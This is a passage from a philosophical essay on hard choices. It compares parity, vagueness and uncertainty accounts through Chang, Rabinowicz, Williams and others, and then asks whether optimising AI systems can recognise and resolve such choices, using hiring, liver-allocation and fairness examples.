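Rabinowicz also explains why certainty about the outcomes can mislead us. When we ask only whether one person is better than the other in each outcome, we ignore the sizes of the possible gains and losses. At a weight of 0.4, the left box is better by 0.96 if the coin lands tails and worse by 0.64 if it lands heads. At 0.6, it is better by 1.04 on heads and worse by 0.56 on tails. The left box's possible gain is larger than its possible loss whichever permissible preference the employer has. Rabinowicz's argument depends only on the order of the four candidates, not on the numbers.

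A program using Hare's rule would calculate the expected score of each box at every weight, discard the right box and open the left one. A program that followed LINK would first compare the contents under heads and under tails. Neither person is better in either case, so it would report both boxes as acceptable and leave the choice to some other rule. If that rule were a random draw, the program would miss the training course half the time.

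The difference matters more when the program makes many such choices. Suppose it makes 1,000 hires with a separate coin toss for each, and the scores add up. With a fair coin, between 35 and 60 per cent of the tosses will almost certainly land heads, and then always opening the left box gives a higher total than always opening the right one, at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6. So someone who follows LINK one hire at a time may always open the right box, while knowing that the whole series will almost certainly turn out worse. That is a good reason to prefer Hare's rule for software that repeats a decision.

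However, Hare's rule depends on the odds. If the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, the right box has the higher expected score at a weight of 0.4, so the rule permits either box. Rabinowicz's argument also doesn't extend to options that are incomparable in his sense. He imagines two outcomes, the painful death of his mother and the painful death of his father, where it might be wrong to prefer either or to be indifferent. He finds two principles equally compelling. The first is that two gambles are incomparable if their outcomes are incomparable however the coin lands, and the second is that swapping equally likely outcomes makes no difference. These principles conflict, and he says he doesn't know how to resolve this.

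The uncertainty account avoids the puzzle. On that account, one of the candidates may in fact be better, so the employer isn't certain that neither box will turn out better. The vagueness account still faces the puzzle because, as Schoenfield points out, a rule like Hare's would make it definitely true that the donor ought to drive east, even though he is certain that neither result is definitely better.

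### Committing and drifting

If A and B are on a par, the employer still has to hire somebody. Chang thinks the employer can do so by creating a new reason. *Hard Choices* distinguishes *given reasons*, which come from facts about the options or from what a person desires, from *will-based reasons*, which a person creates by putting herself behind some feature of an option, an act Chang calls commitment. When the given reasons are on a par, a will-based reason can give a person most reason to choose one option.

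Suppose you are choosing between law, which offers financial security, and philosophy, which offers intellectual excitement. The excitement is already a given reason to choose philosophy. Chang says that if you commit to that excitement, it also becomes a second reason, with a different source. Someone else with the same options might commit to financial security and have most reason to become a lawyer. By committing, each of you becomes a person for whom one of the careers is right, rather than discovering which was better all along.

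A commitment of this kind differs from a promise, which another person has to accept. You can commit on your own and can stop as soon as you no longer stand behind the feature. But you can't use a commitment to justify whatever you like, because will-based reasons come in only when the given reasons are on a par. The employer can commit to B's teamwork but can't make it right to hire someone who is worse than B on both criteria. Chang thinks this limit is an advantage over theories on which all reasons come from the will, since those have trouble explaining why nobody can create a reason to murder someone.

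You can also *drift*. Someone who becomes a lawyer because it is the easiest path, or because it will please her parents, chooses law intentionally but without committing to anything about it. Chang counts drifting as rational too, since it doesn't go against the given reasons. But it still affects what kind of person you become, and she remarks that law schools are full of drifters. Even with a haircut, you can commit to the ease of short hair or drift by accepting whatever cut the salon is offering that day.

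### Whether choosing can create a reason

Many philosophers doubt that anyone can create a reason just by willing it. Promises change people's reasons, but they seem to do so through an existing rule that people should keep their promises. Elson, in his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, notes that Chang's limits on such reasons rule out reasons to commit murder but don't remove this more basic doubt.

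Chang argues that committing to something means willing it to be a reason, and that this activity, like stipulating the meaning of a word, presupposes that it can succeed. But an activity can presuppose that and still fail, as casting a spell does. Stipulation succeeds because words mean what people use them to mean, and the dispute is about whether reasons depend on us in a similar way.

Chang's reply to Raz also raises a problem for her own theory. She objects that wanting the pear can't make choosing it rational unless the want is counted twice or changes the choice. A critic can raise the same objection to commitment. If the employer had a reason to commit to teamwork instead of productivity, that reason should already have counted in favour of B. If she had none, her commitment looks as arbitrary as a coin toss. Chang can answer that nothing is counted twice, because the will-based reason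 didn't exist when the employer compared the candidates. That is a fair answer to the charge of double counting, but it doesn't explain why an arbitrary commitment has more authority than an arbitrary choice.

Elson also examines an argument that Chang draws from deliberation. People often keep thinking about a hard choice after concluding that the reasons don't settle it. Chang suggests that if this is rational, they may be creating reasons, since there is nothing left to discover. Elson replies that deliberation has ordinary benefits and drawbacks. He kept comparing travel insurance policies after finding what seemed to be the best one, to be sure he wasn't making an expensive mistake. And if two bunches of bananas are each better in a different way, it would be silly to stand in the shop deliberating. So deliberating longer can be rational when one option is better and irrational in a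 hard case, which makes it poor evidence that people are creating reasons.

Elson suggests a less mysterious way for people to change their own reasons. If reasons depend on desires, and you can influence your desires, then you have some indirect control over your reasons. When it is indeterminate which of two things you have most reason to do, you might see a therapist who strengthens your desire for the first, or another who strengthens your desire for the second. This works through ordinary causes and may not go as planned.

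Chang would say that committing to something differs from changing a desire, since you can want a career without standing behind it. But her theory needs commitment to create reasons, not only to change how people feel about their options, and her arguments don't establish that it does. Someone who rejects this part of her theory can still accept parity. In Rabinowicz's model, the employer may prefer A or B without first creating a reason.

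## Whether stipulating an answer settles a hard case

Chang proposes two ways to tell whether A and B are on a par or whether "better hire" is vague, which we can't learn by watching the employer choose. One is to stipulate an answer and see whether any question remains. The other is to make several hard choices in a row and ask whether a loss along the way was a mistake.

### What is left to ask

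If you have to say whether a borderline bald man is bald, you can simply stipulate that he is, and Chang thinks this closes the question. But if you stipulate that investment banking is a better career than interior design, it seems just as open as before whether it really is better. She calls this leftover question *resolutional remainder*, and argues as follows:

1. If it is vague whether a word applies to something, an arbitrary stipulation can settle whether it applies.
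2. In a hard case, an arbitrary stipulation that one option is better can't settle how the two compare.
3. So hard cases are not cases of vagueness.

Outside incentives don't count. If someone offers you a million dollars to call the man bald, you have a good reason to do it, but the money has no bearing on whether he is bald. On the supervaluationist account, stipulating means picking one admissible sharpening when nothing in the language favours it over the others. The employer, for example, would announce that *w* is 0.55 and that A is therefore the better hire.

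Chang accepts that some evaluative words are vague. If you add Chanel No. 5 to a pile of excrement drop by drop, the pile eventually stops smelling disgusting, and she thinks we can set the cutoff arbitrarily. Her argument, though, is about comparisons between very different things, such as two careers.

Parity would explain why premise 2 is true. If the careers are on a par, it is false that banking is better, and nobody can make a false claim true by stipulating it. But the uncertainty account explains premise 2 equally well. A doctor can't make a tumour slow-growing by stipulation, and if *w* has a correct value, announcing 0.55 doesn't reveal it. So even if the argument refutes the vagueness account, it gives parity no advantage over uncertainty.

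Epistemicists can reject premise 1, because they think "bald" already has a boundary and the man is on one side of it. The premise is also odd when Chang applies it to metaphysical vagueness. If it is unsettled whether a droplet belongs to a cloud, saying that it does won't make it so. The argument's real target is the view that hard cases come from imprecise language.

### Wasserman's charge of circularity

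In 2004, the philosopher Ryan Wasserman objected to an earlier version of the argument. As Chang reports it, the claim that a question stays open presupposes that one of the three usual relations holds and that we don't know which. But Chang had already argued that hard cases don't always involve this kind of ignorance, so she can't rely on it.

Chang replies that the open question is which relation holds, and that the answer may be parity. This answers Wasserman's objection as stated. But to accept premise 2, you have to believe that there is a truth about how the careers compare and that stipulation can't change it. A supervaluationist thinks there is no such truth beyond what all the sharpenings have in common. Someone who already doubts that "better career" is merely imprecise will find premise 2 obvious, but it won't persuade the people whose view it is meant to refute.

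Wasserman also thinks "bald" is the wrong word to compare with "better", because "bald" describes one man and "better" relates two things. He imagines Harry, who has 100 hairs spread more or less evenly over his scalp, and Curly, who has 99 hairs spread perfectly. It may be vague which of them is balder. If we stipulate that only the number of hairs counts, Curly is balder, and hardly anyone would feel a question remained. So a comparison with two criteria can be easy to settle by stipulation, at least when nothing depends on the result.

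### Vague words that matter

Suppose the social media platform stipulates that harassment begins at the fifth sneering reply. Its moderators now know what to do about the user who sent seven, but he can still ask whether he deserved the penalty. If the platform had drawn the line at nine, the stranger who received the replies could have asked whether he deserved to escape one. So although "harassment" is vague, stipulating where it begins seems to leave open whether the user should be penalized.

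Williams (2016), in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, argues that Chang finds no remainder in borderline cases because her examples have low stakes. He describes a woman, Alpha, who is about to step into a cabinet that will scramble her mind and body. It will be indeterminate whether the person who steps out, Omega, is still Alpha. Alpha will receive some luxuries, and she has to choose whether Omega or a stranger called Beta will do forced labour to pay for them. Omega would have to work twice as hard and twice as long as Beta.

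If Alpha is Omega, she ought to suffer for her own luxuries. If she isn't, somebody else will suffer for them whichever she chooses, so she ought to choose Beta, who would suffer less. Since it is indeterminate whether Alpha is Omega, it is also indeterminate which choice is right. A slightly shorter sentence for Beta wouldn't change this, so the case also passes the small improvement test. Alpha could declare that she is Omega, but that doesn't seem to settle whether she has treated anyone fairly.

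Williams explains why Alpha would go on worrying. By choosing Omega, Alpha commits herself to the view that she is Omega. Someone else in her position could choose Beta, and Alpha would have to judge that person wrong. But both chose in the same groundless way, so Alpha has to regard her own method as unreliable, and she will be tempted to reopen the question. Williams quotes Tom Dougherty, who also thinks that your anxiety about a grave decision should not go away when you learn that the right answer is indeterminate.

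Chang replies that resolutional remainder is not a feeling. A primary school teacher who stipulates that Timmy's finger painting is more beautiful than Tommy's may not care, but how the paintings compare is still open. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks remainder is just anxiety about high stakes. But it doesn't deal with the cabinet case, because Alpha can't make herself Omega by declaring it, however calm she is. She could adopt a sharper meaning of "same person" that includes Omega, but she would still have to ask whether being the same person in that sense makes it fair to give Omega the work, which was her original question.

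Chang also considers the suggestion that evaluative words are vague in a special way that stipulation can't fix. She says its defenders have to explain why these words are special. She adds that if making a word more precise never helps, vagueness plays no part in explaining the difficulty.

Defenders of the vagueness view can answer both points. People care whether "harassment" applies because they think it bears on what the user deserves, and redefining the word doesn't change what he deserves. In the hiring example, vagueness still explains why the employer can't rank A+ above B and why more evidence about them doesn't help, whether or not she can fix the problem by choosing a weight.

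In later work that Chang cites, Dougherty also suggests that social conventions can settle some cases in which morality is indeterminate. If the platform publishes its five-reply limit and users come to rely on it, moderators then have a reason to enforce it. Chang counts a convention as an outside factor, like the million dollars. She asks why an arbitrary choice wouldn't work just as well when the sharpenings are evenly split. One answer is that users can't rely on a moderator's stipulation the way they can rely on a shared rule.

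### Even the bald man

Zeller (2025), in *Against metaphysics by fiat*, disputes premise 1 with the kind of example Chang uses. A borderline bald man resembles both bald men and men who aren't bald. Zeller argues that each resemblance is a reason to classify him with that group, and that stipulating an answer doesn't remove the reasons on the other side.

Zeller supports this with experiments on colour. People who view a series of patches running from orange to yellow may call a patch in the middle yellow, but they tend to call the same patch not yellow when they start from the yellow end. Zeller infers that people classify borderline cases by resemblance, and sees no sign that this is irrational. The experiments are good evidence about how people classify things but weaker evidence about stipulation, because the participants did not stipulate anything.

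A better example is Zeller's pair of men, Herbert and Harry, who are both exactly halfway between bald and not bald. You stipulate that Herbert isn't bald and say nothing about Harry. If the stipulation had settled something about Herbert, it should have made him differ from Harry, but the two men seem as alike as before.

Chang could reply that Zeller sets too high a standard. Zeller counts a question as settled only when there are conclusive reasons for one answer, while Chang requires only that we can know whether the word applies. A supervaluationist can meet Chang's standard by choosing a boundary for "bald", and that would settle Harry's case too.

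But choosing a boundary gives the word a new meaning. We then know whether Herbert is bald in the new sense, but it is still indeterminate whether he was bald in the old one. Likewise, if you fix the weight of salary against creative freedom, you know which career is better by that formula, but the original question is still unanswered. The difference is that we lose interest in the original question about Herbert but not in the one about careers. I think this is the main weakness of the argument from remainder, because how much we care about a question doesn't show why it is hard to answer.

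### Trading down

Chang's other argument concerns choices made in sequence. Suppose you choose an interior design job over a banking job, and then get the chance to switch to the same banking job without its year-end bonus. If both choices are hard, you may choose design and then switch, which leaves you with a worse job than the one you turned down. Chang calls this *normative leakage* and compares it to the money pump, decision theorists' name for a series of trades that leaves someone with less of what they value.

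The employer can lose out in the same way. She plans to hire A and send her on a training course, which would turn A into A+. She changes her mind and chooses B, then switches back to A. By then the course is full, so she gets A without the training.

| Weight on productivity | A+ | B | A | Switch that the weight supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 6.43 | 6.65 | 6.25 | from A+ to B |
| 0.49 | 6.65 | 6.53 | 6.45 | neither |
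| 0.55 | 6.97 | 6.35 | 6.75 | from B to A |

B scores at least as high as A+ only if *w* is about 0.476 or less, and A scores at least as high as B only if *w* is 0.5 or more. So no single sharpening supports both switches. A+ scores higher than A on every sharpening, so the employer has definitely ended up with a worse candidate than she could have had. Chang concludes that on the vagueness account the employer must have made a mistake somewhere. If the candidates are on a par, she was permitted to make each switch, and Chang thinks the employer made no mistake.

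Chang counts this in favour of parity. She asks us to imagine Easy World, where one option is always at least as good as the other and everybody can see which. People there would only have to recognise the right career or spouse. In Chang's view, hard choices give us room to decide for ourselves, including room to change direction and lose something by it. She even says that "the freedom to leak normativity is what hard cases are for".

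But the employer would already have room to decide for herself if she could make one free choice between A+ and B and then had to stick to it. Easy World may show that we need hard choices, but it doesn't show that we need to be allowed to end up worse off through them.

People who change careers at a cost have also usually learned something between the changes. Someone who tries interior design and finds that she misses banking is sensible to go back, even without the bonus. The uncertainty account can explain this, because each decision was reasonable given what she knew at the time. A clear case of leakage requires someone who learns nothing and knows from the start which offers are coming. Suppose the employer knows on Monday that she will switch to B on Tuesday and back to A on Wednesday. Then she is throwing away the training course, which is hard to believe is rational.

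Chang says that the loss has a limit, because each switch is permissible only if the two options are on a par. This limits each switch but not the series. In the hiring example, all of the following switches are between candidates who are on a par at weights from 0.4 to 0.6, with productivity given first:

- from A+ (9.4, 4) to B (5, 8)
- from B to a candidate with (7.7, 4)
- from her to a candidate with (5, 7)
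- from him to a candidate with (7.1, 4)

After four permissible switches, the employer has lost 2.3 points of productivity and gained nothing in teamwork. If she drifts, she could go on in the same way to much worse candidates. Chang notes that commitment can stop this, because an employer who has committed to B's teamwork may have a new reason to keep him.

### Changing the weight between choices

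A defender of vagueness might let the employer use a weight of 0.45 on Tuesday and 0.55 on Wednesday. Chang objects that this would be equivocation, since "better hire" would mean different things in the two choices. But equivocation is a fault within an argument, and the employer is only making two separate choices. People often use "tall" with different cut-offs on different occasions without making a mistake.

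Williams has a better reason for forbidding the change. On his account, the employer may do anything that isn't determinately wrong. She may make either switch on its own because some weight supports it, but making both is determinately wrong because no single weight supports both. So once she has chosen B over A+, she has to act as if the weight were 0.476 or less, or her choices as a whole will be determinately wrong. Williams calls this *binding*.

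This assumes we should judge the two switches together. A more permissive defender of vagueness could say that by Wednesday A+ is no longer available, so the employer only has to compare A with B, and some sharpenings favour A. On this view she may lose the training course without making a mistake in either choice, just as Chang says.

Defenders of parity can adopt the strict rule too, and Chang once accepted something like it. Williams quotes her *Parity, interval value, and choice*, which describes the same series of trades and concludes that a person's other choices must limit which option that person may take. In Chang's later work, only a commitment limits the options in this way. The case for binding is the same whether A and B are on a par or the weight is vague, since the employer ends up with the same inferior candidate. Leakage therefore bears on whether we should judge choices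 singly or together, but we can't use it to decide which account of hard cases is correct.

Broome tries to explain why someone who changes her mind may regret her first choice more than her second. According to Chang, he spreads the error over the series of choices, so that most of it can fall on the original decision to leave banking. Chang replies that Broome still has to find an error somewhere, and that sometimes there is none. That is plausible when the second offer comes as a surprise, but much less so when the chooser expected it.

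### When a coin toss is acceptable

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang claims that choosing at random is always intrinsically permissible under uncertainty, incomparability or indeterminacy, but never in a hard choice. She uses "hard choice" to mean a choice between options on a par. "Intrinsically" means judging only by how the options relate to each other, so the time a coin toss might save you doesn't count. She compares choosing under uncertainty to choosing between two black boxes. She says that incomparable options are outside the scope of rational choice, and that if a concept is vague, you may make it more precise either way.

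The claim about uncertainty is false if you can easily find out more. A doctor shouldn't toss a coin between surgery and monitoring when a simple scan would show how fast the tumour is growing. Similarly, learning *w* raises the employer's expected score from 6.5 to 6.7. If finding out lowers her score by 0.05 points, she still expects to score 0.15 points more than by tossing a coin between A and B.

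Chang could reply that looking for information is a third option, and that she is discussing only the other two. Even then, a coin toss can be a mistake. If every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is equally likely, an employer who tosses a coin between A+ and B loses 0.1 points on average compared with hiring A+. The black boxes are a good comparison only if you know nothing that favours either box.

Williams describes a case of indeterminacy in which tossing a coin seems plainly wrong. Alpha can pay for her luxuries by working before she enters the cabinet, or she can leave the work to Omega. If Alpha is Omega, the two plans are morally equivalent. If she isn't, leaving the work to Omega is repugnant. It is indeterminate whether leaving the work to Omega is wrong, but Alpha should obviously do the work herself.

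The claim also conflicts with Chang's argument about leakage. Suppose "better hire" is vague, and the employer tosses a coin between A+ and B. If B wins, she tosses again between B and A. She has a one in four chance of ending up with A. If every toss is permissible, she can end up with A without doing anything wrong, but Chang says that vagueness rules this out. To avoid the conflict, Chang would have to say that an earlier toss can restrict a later one, and then it isn't always permissible to toss a coin under vagueness.

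A coin toss seems fine for a hard choice like the holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona. Chang can say that the toss is fine only because it saves time, which is an outside reason, but it would seem just as fine for a traveller with time to spare. Chang also allows people to drift into an option. If the coin lands on Lisbon and the traveller goes because Lisbon is cheaper, she has chosen it for a reason that counts in its favour, which looks very much like drifting.

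The best defence of Chang's claim is that tossing a coin treats the options as if it didn't matter which you got, and that this attitude suits only equally good options. This is convincing for Sartre's student. But a coin toss is also callous when Alpha uses it to decide who does forced labour, and the difficulty in that case comes from indeterminacy. In both cases, the high stakes explain what is wrong with tossing a coin at least as well as parity does.

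### Sorting hard cases by what they require

Henrik Andersson and Anders Herlitz think the debate between vagueness and parity has reached an impasse over whether vague words must always allow arbitrary stipulation. Philosophers usually recognise vague words by their borderline cases, their lack of sharp boundaries and the sorites paradox, but none of these settles whether stipulation must always be allowed. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang herself allows that there might be a kind of vagueness whose borderline cases always stay open to argument, though she adds that somebody would have to explain it.

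Andersson and Herlitz propose to classify hard cases by what a reasonable person has to do about them. They call an option *maximal* if it isn't determinately worse than any alternative. If the employer can choose among A, A+ and B, then A+ and B are maximal, and A is not, because A+ is better. When it isn't determined that either of two maximal options is better or that they are equally good, the case falls into one of two classes:

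- It is *dispositive* if it is reasonable to take any maximal option simply because it is maximal.
- It is *non-dispositive* if the chooser needs a further reason, independent of the ones that failed to rank the options.

Choosing between an apple and a pear for a snack is normally dispositive, while choosing between a legal and an academic career is not. A case tends to be dispositive when little is at stake and a further reason would take a lot of effort to find, and non-dispositive when a lot is at stake and a further reason is easier to find. It can also depend on the person. A musician who wants to save her energy for music may take whichever fruit is nearest, while someone who loves weighing up small decisions may want a reason.

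If the platform's decision about the seventh sneering reply only affects whether that message stays up, the case is probably dispositive, so the moderator can settle it by stipulating an answer. If removal also means a permanent ban, the word "harassment" is just as vague, but the case is non-dispositive, and she needs a further reason, such as whether the stranger had asked the user to stop.

The committee comparing Eunice and Janice faces a non-dispositive case if it is filling a permanent post. It could look for a reason unrelated to philosophical talent, such as a shortage of people to teach ethics, which would favour Janice. Chang might object that the committee would then be comparing the candidates in a different respect. It would be, but it is free to do so.

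The clinic's choice between surgery and monitoring doesn't belong in either class. The tumour's growth rate determines which option is better, and the doctor doesn't know it. She needs a prognosis, and a further reason unrelated to the patient's years of good health would be a poor substitute. This is a problem for the classification, because an employer who can't tell whether *w* has a correct value can't tell whether the classification covers her case. Andersson and Herlitz raise a similar problem for defenders of vagueness and parity, who they think still need to explain how their cases differ from ones where information is missing. They admit that they have no full account of when a case is dispositive and when it is non-dispositive.

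Their rough guide also doesn't settle what to do when the stakes are high and finding a further reason would be very burdensome or harmful. For example, a health service choosing between two ways of allocating livers may have to consult thousands of people to find a reason they could all accept, and patients may die in the meantime.

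## Whether optimising systems can recognise and resolve hard choices

A health service with no time to consult the public might let software choose between its two ways of allocating livers. Goodman argues that if the two are on a par, this is a choice AI cannot resolve. He accepts Chang's account of parity and adds a claim about how engineers build AI systems:

1. Machine learning needs an objective function.
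2. An objective function presupposes completeness.
3. Parity violates completeness, so no objective function can represent how two options on a par compare.
4. So AI can't resolve a choice between options that are on a par.

Goodman applies the argument to supervised learning, in which an algorithm learns from examples with known answers, and to reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and receives rewards. The computer scientist Richard Sutton has proposed that all goals amount to maximizing the total of a single numerical reward. Goodman thinks parity refutes both this proposal and the hope of Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, to solve intelligence and then use it "to solve everything else".

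Steps 2 and 3 are correct for any system that gives each option a single score, but step 4 doesn't follow from them, because an objective function often ranks something other than the options. The model that Drago and colleagues propose has a loss function that gives every version of the model one number. The ranking of versions is therefore complete, but the model can still label candidates A and B incomparable.

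Goodman points out that when a designer wants the algorithm to maximize a person's utility, the objective function and the utility function are the same. In that case, step 3 applies to the options. But the designer doesn't have to use only one function.

### More than one function

In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann showed that, under certain conditions, a single function can give X a higher number than Y whenever an agent prefers X to Y, even if the agent's preferences are incomplete. But the function also ranks pairs between which the agent has no preference. For example, with a weight of 0.5, the employer's formula correctly puts A+ above A, but it also puts A+ above B.

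In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that if an agent's preferences over gambles satisfy the standard axioms except completeness, a set of utility functions can represent them. The agent finds X at least as good as Y exactly when X's expected utility is at least as high as Y's on every function in the set. Sen's rule for comparing social arrangements works in much the same way.

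Two functions are enough for the hiring example, one with a weight of 0.4 and one with 0.6. Each candidate's total changes linearly with the weight, so a candidate who is ahead at both weights is also ahead at every weight in between. A program that compares both totals will report that A+ is better than A, that neither ranks above or below B, and that two candidates who match on both totals are equal. A few lines of ordinary code can therefore pass the small improvement test, because the mathematical limit applies to what a single number can represent and a program can use more than one.

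The program would give the same output under uncertainty, vagueness or parity, so Goodman could fairly say that recognising parity takes more than finding that two options are unranked.

### Liver policies on a Pareto front

Wang argues that AI agents face two problems in hard cases, where he calls the options incommensurable. The *Identification Problem* is that current agents can't distinguish incommensurable options from equal ones or from pairs in which one is better. The *Resolution Problem* is that even an agent that could distinguish them would be unable to settle the choice the way people do.

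A weighted sum can't identify hard cases, for the reason Goodman gives. Engineers who don't want to fix the weights often compute a *Pareto front* instead. An option is on the front if no alternative is better on one objective without being worse on another. Bertsimas and colleagues did this for liver policies under seven distribution schemes, so that policymakers could discard any policy that did worse than another on some objectives and no better on the rest. Policymakers would still have to choose between the policies on the front.

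Wang's point is that a front doesn't show which of the remaining choices are hard. Suppose there are three policies, with these invented figures:

| Policy | Deaths a year | Average distance a liver travels |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1,500 | 200 km |
| Q | 1,400 | 201 km |
| R | 1,380 | 450 km |

All three are on the front, because each policy with fewer deaths requires more transport. But Q is obviously better than P, since it prevents 100 deaths for one extra kilometre, while the choice between Q and R may be hard. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, both of which can be Pareto optimal. The front also doesn't show whether two options are equally good. Somebody may value three apples and four oranges exactly as much as one apple and seven oranges, or may have no preference between the two bundles without valuing them equally. Both bundles are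 on the front in either case.

Wang concludes that AI agents designed as optimisers can't identify hard choices. This is too strong if it covers every system that uses optimisation. Suppose the health service thinks that preventing one death is worth between 5 and 20 km of extra average distance. Moving from P to Q then brings a benefit worth at least 500 km and adds only 1 km, so Q ranks above P. Moving from Q to R brings a benefit worth between 100 and 400 km and adds 249 km, so Q and R stay unranked. Wang accepts that a system like this could work, since he proposes one in which several scoring rules have to agree. His argument holds for a single weighted sum and for a front with nothing added to it. The health service would still have to justify the figures of 5 and 20 km.

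### What happens when a system misses a hard choice

Wang expects three problems. The first, the *blockage problem*, affects attempts to align AI systems with human values. If no exact set of weights on efficiency and fairness is correct, a designer who picks one misrepresents those values. Pure utilitarianism avoids the problem, as do theories whose principles have a strict order of priority, but Wang thinks few people working on alignment adopt such theories.

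The misrepresentation may do less harm than the name suggests. If every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible, a program that always uses 0.5 never hires anyone the employer ought to reject. But it wrongly reports that the runner-up is worse, which matters when someone relies on the report, for instance to tell an unsuccessful applicant why she wasn't hired.

The second is the *untrustworthiness problem*, which is that we might be suspicious of a machine that never finds a choice hard. We would likewise think something was wrong with Sartre's student if he had chosen between his mother and the war without difficulty. But this suspicion is a poor guide to how well a machine chooses, and a designer could remove it by making the machine pause and sound troubled.

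The *unreliability problem* is more serious, because it affects systems that learn from people's choices. Someone who goes to Lisbon may have preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by thinking further. The record of the choice is the same in each case. Suppose the employer tosses a coin and hires B over A. An assistant that treats the hire as a preference will infer that her weight is below 0.5. If it started with an even spread from 0.4 to 0.6, it will estimate the weight at 0.45. It will then recommend B over A+ on the basis of the coin toss.

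Wang doesn't think every system needs to recognise hard choices. Older decision software couldn't recognise them, and people were mostly content with it. He thinks the problem matters more now because AI systems have more general uses and less direct supervision. A self-driving car that handed every hard choice back to its driver would be dangerous.

### Philosophers, computer scientists and one job

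Sahlgren and Laitinen, in *Computing Apples and Oranges?*, imagine a technology company that wants to hire an ethicist. Alex and Bill are academic philosophers, and Connie is a computer scientist with experience of ethical development in industry. The company's software ranks Alex slightly above Bill, perhaps because Alex has published one more paper. Whether it could also rank Alex against Connie depends on the theory of value:

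- *Eliminativists* think that every apparent hard case has a ranking. They can trust the software if it measures the right things accurately.
- If Alex and Connie are on a par, the software should produce a partial ranking, with Alex above Bill but neither above nor below Connie.
- The philosopher Nien-hê Hsieh holds that some values are "clumpy". Candidates fall into classes, such as "top-notch" and "unsuitable", and everyone in a class is equally good. Alex could then score 0.9 and Bill 0.89 without Alex being the better hire.

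Hsieh's view keeps trichotomy, but it has the same problem as treating small differences in score as ties. If the extra paper makes Alex a better hire, Alex and Bill belong in different classes. Connie must then be better than Bill or worse than Alex, whichever class she is in.

The theories also differ over positive action. Finnish law allows an employer to favour someone from an underrepresented group among applicants with "roughly the same qualifications". Suppose B belongs to such a group. A single score with a weight of 0.5 puts A+ ahead, so an eliminativist who trusts the score needs another reason, such as equity, to justify hiring B, the less qualified applicant. If A+ and B are on a par, the employer can choose B without hiring a less qualified applicant.

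Sahlgren and Laitinen find that the usual methods of correcting bias don't implement this rule. An employer that uses different cut-offs or separate models for different groups no longer assesses everyone by the same criteria. Moving borderline members of the underrepresented group above the cut-off doesn't help when two people are competing for one position. A program with a range of weights could apply the rule by choosing the candidate from the underrepresented group only when the range leaves the pair unranked.

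In *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, Laitinen and Sahlgren think parity would be harder for machines to handle than its rivals. They argue that because parity isn't transitive, the training data would have to record it pair by pair, as data about who loves whom would. For 1,000 applicants that means 499,500 pairs. But in the hiring example, two totals for each candidate are enough to work out which pairs are unranked. Vagueness also raises the same difficulty for software, because on that account it is unsettled whether A+ beats B and whether B beats A, although A+ definitely beats A.

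They also note that differences in the data often don't match differences in value, which applies to every theory. A tenth car adds much less to its owner's life than the first did, and a machine with one part missing may be worthless. If a hiring program gives the same credit for every publication, it may be wrong about Alex and Bill even before Connie is considered.

### Two definitions of fairness

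Designers may face a hard choice before their algorithm ranks anybody. Goodman considers an algorithm that recommends job applicants and should be fair to men and women. He cites a survey of more than twenty definitions of fairness in machine learning, and a proof by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that three plausible fairness conditions generally can't all hold at once.

Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, and 50 of the women but only 20 of the men would do it well. One definition of fairness, *equalized odds*, requires the algorithm to recommend suitable women and suitable men at the same rate, and unsuitable women and unsuitable men at the same rate. The algorithm can meet this definition by recommending 80 per cent of suitable applicants and 20 per cent of unsuitable ones in each group.

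| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants it recommends | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Unsuitable applicants it recommends | 10 of 50 | 16 of 80 |
| Share of its recommendations that are suitable | 80 per cent | 50 per cent |

Another definition requires a recommendation to be equally reliable for both groups. The algorithm fails this one, because 80 per cent of the women it recommends are suitable but only half of the men are. The designers could fix this by cutting the number of unsuitable men it recommends from 16 to 4, so that 16 of the 20 men it recommends are suitable. But then an unsuitable woman has a 20 per cent chance of being recommended and an unsuitable man only 5 per cent, which violates equalized odds. With these numbers of suitable applicants, an algorithm that recommends some suitable people can meet both definitions only if it never recommends an unsuitable one.

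Goodman infers that some definitions of fairness are on a par, but the arithmetic shows only that the designers have to choose between them. Safety and price also conflict in car design, yet sometimes one design is clearly better overall. Goodman also relies on the philosopher W. B. Gallie's notion of an "essentially contested concept", one that people dispute with respectable arguments that never settle the matter. But people on each side of such a dispute may be sure of their own view, like the two managers who each had a clear favourite.

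To show parity, Goodman would need something like a small-improvement case, which he doesn't give. For example, the designers might narrow the gap in reliability from 30 points to 28 without violating equalized odds, and find that the improved algorithm was still no fairer than its rival.

Sahlgren and Laitinen object that calling all these trade-offs hard choices rules out the possibility that fairness itself favours one answer. For example, fairness may require whatever most benefits the people who are worst off. They add that some conflicts depend on present circumstances. If training raised the number of suitable men from 20 to 50, the original algorithm would meet both definitions. So they would rather test and improve the definitions than commit to one of them.

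### Whether a machine can commit

Goodman thinks designers have to commit to a definition, in Chang's sense of putting themselves behind it. He holds that only people can do this, and that delegating such a choice to AI is "not only impossible" but "unconscionable".

This claim doesn't depend on objective functions. A program could find A and B unranked, draw a weight at random from the range, and use that weight from then on. Goodman would deny that the program had committed to anything, because it has no will to put behind B's teamwork. That may be right, but a program could lack a will however many objective functions it had. His claim also depends on Chang's view that commitment creates reasons, which her arguments don't establish.

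Chang allows people to drift into one of two options that are on a par. Goodman thinks this is dangerous when the stakes are high, and gives the example of the narrator of Albert Camus's novel *The Stranger*, who drifts into murder. But not killing the man was plainly better, so the example doesn't show what is wrong with drifting when neither option is better.

Laitinen and Sahlgren agree that robots can't commit. They compare commitments to promises and contracts, which bind people because those who make them have the authority to do so. They also doubt that designers can commit on a robot's behalf. Suppose the designers of a delivery robot make it prefer a quiet route to a fast one whenever the two are on a par. Laitinen and Sahlgren raise three objections to this:

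- The robot now treats the quiet route as better, so it doesn't recognise the choice as hard.
- It may meet new hard cases, such as the quiet route against a slightly faster version of the fast one.
- The designers may lack the authority to decide. Nobody can make a meeting's decisions before the meeting takes place.

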